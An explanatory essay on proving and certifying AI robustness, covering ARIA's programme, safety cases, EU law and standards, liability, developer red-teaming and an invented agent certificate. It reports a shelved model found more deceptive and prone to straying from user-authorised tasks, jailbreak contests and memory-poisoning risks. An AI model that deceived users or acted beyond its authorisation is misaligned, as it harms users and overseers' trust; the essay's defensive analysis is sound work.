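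In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple explains in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

The programme later dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems, such as energy networks and supply chains, and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but events proved this wrong. In May 2026 Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

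These changes don't show that the proofs were impossible. Rapid progress in AI made premise 3 more plausible for software, while competition made the proposed rule harder to introduce. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to go through it, whereas proven software in a water plant can resist attacks from an AI system whose developer proved nothing about it. The plant can also use that software without an international agreement.

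The programme now funds teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each result. ARIA has not yet announced the first teams. Their results should show how much proofs help against real attackers, but will provide little evidence about whether anyone can specify safe behaviour for a general-purpose assistant.

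### Safety cases and defeaters

The main alternative to requiring proof is requiring a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as tests, calculations or proofs. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

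A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, but people can also write one to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record must be safe.

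Developers can test a safety argument by looking for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt it. A defeater may be a reason to doubt a claim ("workers sometimes run"), the evidence for it ("testers used a clean sensor"), or the inference from the evidence to the claim ("the proof is about the design, and the installed software may differ"). John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed measuring confidence in an argument by the number of listed defeaters that the developer has ruled out.

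For the warehouse robot, a review might produce this list:

| Doubt | Response | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping distance is wrong | Machine-checked proof | Yes |
| The installed software differs from the design | Verified code and a fingerprint check | Yes |
| The brakes are too weak under a full load | Braking tests with the heaviest load | Yes |
| The sensor misses dark clothing | Tests with many fabrics | Yes |
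| A person steps out from behind a shelf | Barriers at blind corners | Yes |
| A technician installs an unapproved update | The robot accepts only signed updates | Yes |
| An outsider takes control over the network | The brake controller has no network connection | Yes |
| Oil on the floor weakens the braking | None yet | No |
| A worker runs towards the robot | None yet | No |
| Dust covers the sensor | None yet | No |

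The robot's developer has removed seven of the ten doubts about its safety, which Goodenough and colleagues would write as 7|10. This score does not mean that the robot has a 70% probability of being safe. Even at 9|10, the robot could be very dangerous if the remaining doubt is about oil on the floor and oil leaks there every week.

Suppose the developer now slows the robot to half a metre per second and adds a sensor check every morning. On an oily floor, where $b$ falls to 1, the robot and a walking person need about 1.4 metres. On a dry floor, the robot and a person running at five metres per second need about 1.2 metres. Both distances are under two metres, so the developer marks the last three doubts as removed and reports 10|10.

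A worker who runs towards the robot across an oily floor can still get hurt, because the two then need about 3.2 metres. The review listed oil and running separately, and nobody considered them together. When someone points this out, the score falls to 10|11, although the robot is exactly as dangerous as it was before. The same limitation applies to every such list:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i + u.$$

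Here $p_i$ is the probability of harm from listed doubt $i$ after treatment, and $u$ is the probability of harm from anything unlisted. Removing all ten doubts can bring the sum close to zero, but the score gives no information about $u$. A reviewer who lists only three doubts and removes them all gets a perfect 3|3. Comparing the list with a second team's list is more informative than the score, as it is for weaknesses in cryptography.

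It is especially hard to rule out that a very capable AI system behaved well only because it recognised the test, and more tests of the same kind don't help. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described arguments that don't rely on good behaviour alone, such as that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe or that outside controls would stop it. A proof can strongly support the second argument when the controls are ordinary software.

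The two approaches are therefore compatible. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a "positive safety case" with quantitative guarantees, based on theory, experiments or both. A regulator could require a safety case for every very capable system and insist on proof for the claims that allow it. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The regulator could reasonably insist on proof that the machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list. To prove that it never makes anything dangerous, the developer would need a model of what every possible sequence does in the body. Until biologists have such a model, the regulator has to judge the evidence for that claim, and should pay other biologists to look for reasons for doubt that the developer missed.

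## What laws, standards and developers require today

No major AI law requires developers to prove that a system is robust to all known risks. Legislators use terms such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "acceptable", so someone has to judge how much robustness is enough. The most detailed binding rules are European.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. Some systems count as high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading students or policing. Others count because they are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or because they help keep such products safe.

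The robustness requirements for these systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

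Article 9 covers risk management. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must then reduce them until the residual risk, meaning what is left after treatment, "is judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard and also to the system as a whole:

$$r_k \leq \tau_k \;\text{ for every hazard } k, \qquad R \leq \tau.$$

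Here $r_k$ is the residual risk from hazard $k$, $R$ is the overall residual risk, and $\tau_k$ and $\tau$ are their respective acceptable levels. The overall limit matters because small risks add up, just as the chances of error in separate certificates do.

The Act gives no values for these limits. Providers must test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, and for most uses in Annex III they also assess their own compliance. Article 9 covers foreseeable risks as well as the known ones in a list $K$, but it requires much less for each risk, so a system can comply even if some attacks succeed.

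*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to the safety-regulation principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. On that reading, cheaper proofs could raise the legal standard without any change to the law. If the cost of verifying a robot's brake controller fell from €3 million to €30,000, a manufacturer who had only tested the controller would find it harder to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. But the duty is to reduce the risk, so the manufacturer could still choose an equally effective measure, such as a fence.

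The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The article lists five classes of threat: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Providers must take measures against these "where appropriate", which may consist of detecting and responding to an attack. A provider could therefore comply with Article 15 even if an attack succeeded before anyone stopped it, though that would violate the formula for universal robustness.

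### Stricter rules for particular harms and weaknesses

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators wanted to forbid these outputs altogether, but they did not require proof that a system could never produce them. A provider may still sell a general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material, provided the generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also plan for foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards and correct any misuse they observe or others report.

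The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, comes closer to a standard of "all known risks". It bars manufacturers from selling digital products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

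However, a vulnerability in this sense is a weakness in a particular product, such as a bug in its login code, which is much narrower than a threat class. A manufacturer can comply by fixing every weakness that anyone has found, without proving that there are no others. It is unclear how the rule applies to language models. If regulators counted every published, still-working jailbreak as a known exploitable vulnerability, few chatbots could stay on sale.

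Separately, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with building weapons. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Most of these providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. It requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust to attacks such as jailbreaks, and a safety margin to allow for errors in the risk assessment. The margin is a sensible response to unlisted risks, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how large it should be.

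### A robustness standard that does not exist yet

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Tamponi and colleagues explain that Article 15 sets goals without naming a metric, a threshold or a test, so a provider who reads it still won't know how to comply. They trace this to the Act's attempt to cover all high-risk AI with the same wording. A self-driving car, for instance, needs protection against people who tamper with its inputs, while an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not.

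The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that companies may follow voluntarily. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can supply these details. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that providers could update as methods improve. The shared collection would also reduce the risk that a fixed standard requires tests attackers have already learned to beat.

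There is no robustness standard of either kind yet. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), told companies that the main one would be prEN 18229-2, a European draft then called "Accuracy and Robustness". By July 2026, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Robustness has moved to a new Part 5. The German standards institute DIN's entry for that project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

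| Document | Subject | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft out for comment |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | In development |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project just begun |

The robustness project began just under sixteen months before the first high-risk rules apply. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the start of the cybersecurity standard's project to November 2024 and its draft to June 2026, about 19 months later. At the same pace, a draft of the robustness standard would appear around March 2028, after the first deadline and about five months before the second, and the final version would take longer.

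It may well be quicker, because the committee had already worked on robustness under the old number. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for these standards, also decided to let some AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. The committee then deals with consultation comments in the next version, so the first may contain faults reviewers have already pointed out.

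After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Regulators then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching parts of the Act. This helps the provider legally, but the system's robustness still depends on how good the standard's tests are.

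### ISO/IEC 24029 and the meaning of "any circumstances"

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 describes how to prove the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview, and Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, the mathematical techniques that verifiers use. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* gives the scope of Part 2 as how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties". A company that wants a proof can follow Part 2, but the AI Act does not require it to.

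AESIA's guide describes several properties that a developer might check. Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, as in the spam certificates. Sensitivity limits how far the output may move, which suits a system that controls an insulin pump:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \leq \tau \quad \text{for every permitted change from } x \text{ to } x'.$$

Reachability concerns a system that acts repeatedly, and whether its actions can ever lead to a state it should avoid, such as an overdose.

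The draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), keeps the definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", but calls this a general goal that covers several properties. It requires developers to describe the domain in which the system will work and the disturbances it has to withstand, so robustness is tested within stated limits. For example, a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany should cope with a poor microphone. Developers can also measure how well it handles Austrian German, but that doesn't mean they designed it for Austrians.

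Several of the draft's requirements address weaknesses in earlier certificates. Developers must test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. If they move a network to different hardware, they should check whether changes in precision or in the order of calculations affect its robustness. After deployment, they must regularly collect new data and repeat the tests, more often for riskier uses. But they choose the thresholds themselves and need only justify the choice in writing.

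An example in AESIA's guide shows how much weaker a test can be than a proof. A system that detects false reports should not change its verdict because of a few words, so the testers randomly replace 5% of the words in each sample report and run the system again. In a 200-word report, there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose the ten words to replace, before counting the possible replacements, and a person who wants a false report to pass will not choose at random. The guide acknowledges that such results apply only near the samples tested, and recommends more extensive testing. It also advises providers to build systems that can stop safely when their robustness is in doubt.

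### Liability for defects that nobody could discover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a rule for unknown risks. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate people for injury, property damage and loss of personal data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

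Under the development-risk defence, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The relevant time includes the period when the product is still under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can update its AI software usually keeps that control. If researchers publish a problem a year after launch and the company does nothing, it may therefore lose the defence. Member states can also withhold the defence in some cases.

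The previous directive, from 1985, had nearly the same defence, so older cases suggest how courts may read the new directive. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that manufacturers are judged against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, whether or not they had it, provided that it was accessible. The court's adviser gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read it. It would be much harder for a manufacturer to excuse not knowing about an attack listed in MITRE's public catalogue.

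A 2001 English case about infected blood is more important for AI. It was brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they had no test to show which. The court decided that the defence does not apply once a risk is known, even if nobody can detect it in the individual product. Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in 1995, in a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a crack too fine to detect.

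By the same reasoning, a company could not defend itself by showing that nobody had previously written the exact prompt that made its system cause an injury. Prompt injection is a known risk, and the new prompt is only an instance of it. The company would do better to argue that the attack belonged to a class that nobody had described. Much would then depend on the level of detail $g$, since the company would favour narrow classes and the injured person broad ones. No court has settled how to apply the defence to such attacks.

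Better AI could also make the defence harder to use. A manufacturer will struggle to show that a flaw was undiscoverable if a public model could have found it in an hour.

### What developers test before release

The largest AI companies have published frameworks that set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI suggests judging robustness by how much effort expert and automated red teams need to get past the safeguards, by the results of jailbreak bounties, and by how often jailbreaks occur in use. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, staff write a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and a committee decides whether to release it. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required evidence that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. All three frameworks rely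 on tests and on people's judgement of the results.

Anthropic's early tests of its classifiers show the limits of this evidence. The company was looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning single approaches that work on a whole set of forbidden questions. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found none, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all the questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first result was good evidence about the prototype, but it could not support the same claim about a different version facing different attackers.

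In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

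The distinction matters because the argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model, whereas a good safeguard may keep working. The review also shows the value of letting outsiders see private evidence. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September 2026 that cited The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the newspaper, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

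One clear failure in a test can justify holding a model back, but a pass is much less conclusive. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The release shows that the company judged the evidence good enough, but not that anyone had proved the model safe. In both cases, the company applied a standard it had set itself.

### Continuous updating

NIST recommends replacing "one and done" security, in which a developer builds defences once and then relies on them, with an approach that Vassilev proposed alongside his theorem on guardrails. In this approach, red teams constantly look for new attacks, developers update the guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

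A simple calculation shows how these parts could make attacks unprofitable. Suppose a new exploit costs an attacker $c$ to find and earns $v$ an hour until the operator fixes it after $T$ hours. If it works on $n$ companies' systems, the attacker's profit is

$$nvT - c.$$

With $c$ = €20,000, $v$ = €500 and one target, an exploit that lasts ten days earns the attacker €100,000 in profit. If the operator fixes it after one day, the attacker loses €8,000. But if ten companies use the same guardrail and each takes a day to fix it, the profit is €100,000 again. Companies that use the same guardrail therefore need to warn each other about exploits. Limiting what an agent can do lowers $v$, and constant red-teaming raises $c$ by removing the easy exploits.

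AI can lower $c$. If a model finds the same exploit for €2,000, the operator has to fix it within four hours to make the attack against one company unprofitable. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers who don't care about money, such as a government that wants to disrupt a power grid.

The OECD's non-binding principle on robustness calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a misbehaving system. Recovery works best when people can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a mistaken payment. When the harm is irreversible, as when a stranger has read someone's medical record, a proof that blocks the action is more useful than a fast response.

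### An illustration: a dated certificate for a customer-service agent

A certificate with an expiry date can combine proof with continuous updating. In an invented example, a furniture shop has an AI agent that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and gives refunds of up to €100. The agent would not normally be high-risk under the AI Act, so no law would require such a certificate.

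The certificate is dated 7 December 2026 and expires on 7 March 2027. It uses the December 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten for agentic applications as its threat list, and states one property for each entry that applies.

| Threat class | Certified or tested property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | The agent sticks to the shop's business | Red team: 12 of 5,000 attempts succeeded |
| Tool misuse | Refunds stay within the limit | Proof |
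| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent sees only the logged-in customer's orders | Proof |
| Supply chain | The software matches the version that testers examined | Daily fingerprint check |
| Unexpected code execution | None needed | The agent has no tool that runs code |
| Memory poisoning | Nothing carries over between conversations | Proof |
| Insecure communication between agents | None needed | There is only one agent |
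| Cascading failures | Refunds stop at €5,000 a day | Proof |
| Abuse of people's trust | The agent makes no false promises | Sample: 2 false promises in 3,000 conversations |
| Rogue agents | The agent doesn't pursue other aims | Tests and monitoring |

The four proofs are feasible because they concern ordinary software around the language model. For refunds, let $M$ be the set of everything the model could output, $p_o$ the price of order $o$ in euros, and $R_o(m)$ the total refunded on that order. The proof shows that

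$$\forall m \in M \;\; \forall o: \quad R_o(m) \leq \min(p_o,\, 100).$$

It holds even if an attacker controls every word the model writes, but it does not stop a customer from lying about a broken chair and receiving €100. The daily limit keeps the total loss from such lies to €5,000 a day, but a group of liars can use up the day's refunds and make honest customers wait for a human.

The sample result is weaker. With two false promises in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.21% at 95% confidence. For an agent that has 20,000 conversations a month, that is up to about 42 false promises. These can cost a company money. In 2024, a tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The rate also applies only to ordinary customers, and someone who tries to obtain a false promise will probably succeed more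 often.

The certificate also needs a minimum standard of usefulness, and the shop requires the agent to handle at least 80% of legitimate requests properly. The agent did so for 2,520 of the 3,000 in the sample, or 84%, and at 95% confidence the true share is at least 82.9%.

The certificate lists the assumptions behind the proofs. They all assume that the order database has the right prices and owners, the login system keeps strangers out, the servers run the certified code, and the program that checked the proofs is sound. The proof about memory also assumes that the order records contain no text written by customers, because an attacker could otherwise leave instructions there for the agent to read in a later conversation.

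Some events void only part of the certificate:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the language model | The test and sample results lapse, but the four proofs still hold |
| The shop changes the refund software | The proofs about refunds lapse |
| The shop lets the agent read customers' delivery notes | The proof about memory and the test results lapse |
| The shop adds a tool or a second agent | The whole certificate lapses |
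| Someone finds a relevant bug in the proof checker | The proofs are suspended until a corrected checker accepts them |
| OWASP publishes a new edition | The certificate stays true of the old list, but the shop must review the new one |

Unlike the other events, a new edition of the list makes no certified claim false, but the shop can no longer describe the old list as current. Similarly, if nothing had changed, the proofs would be as valid on 8 March as on 7 March. The expiry date is needed mainly for the tests and samples, because customers start asking different questions and attackers learn new methods even when the shop doesn't change its software.
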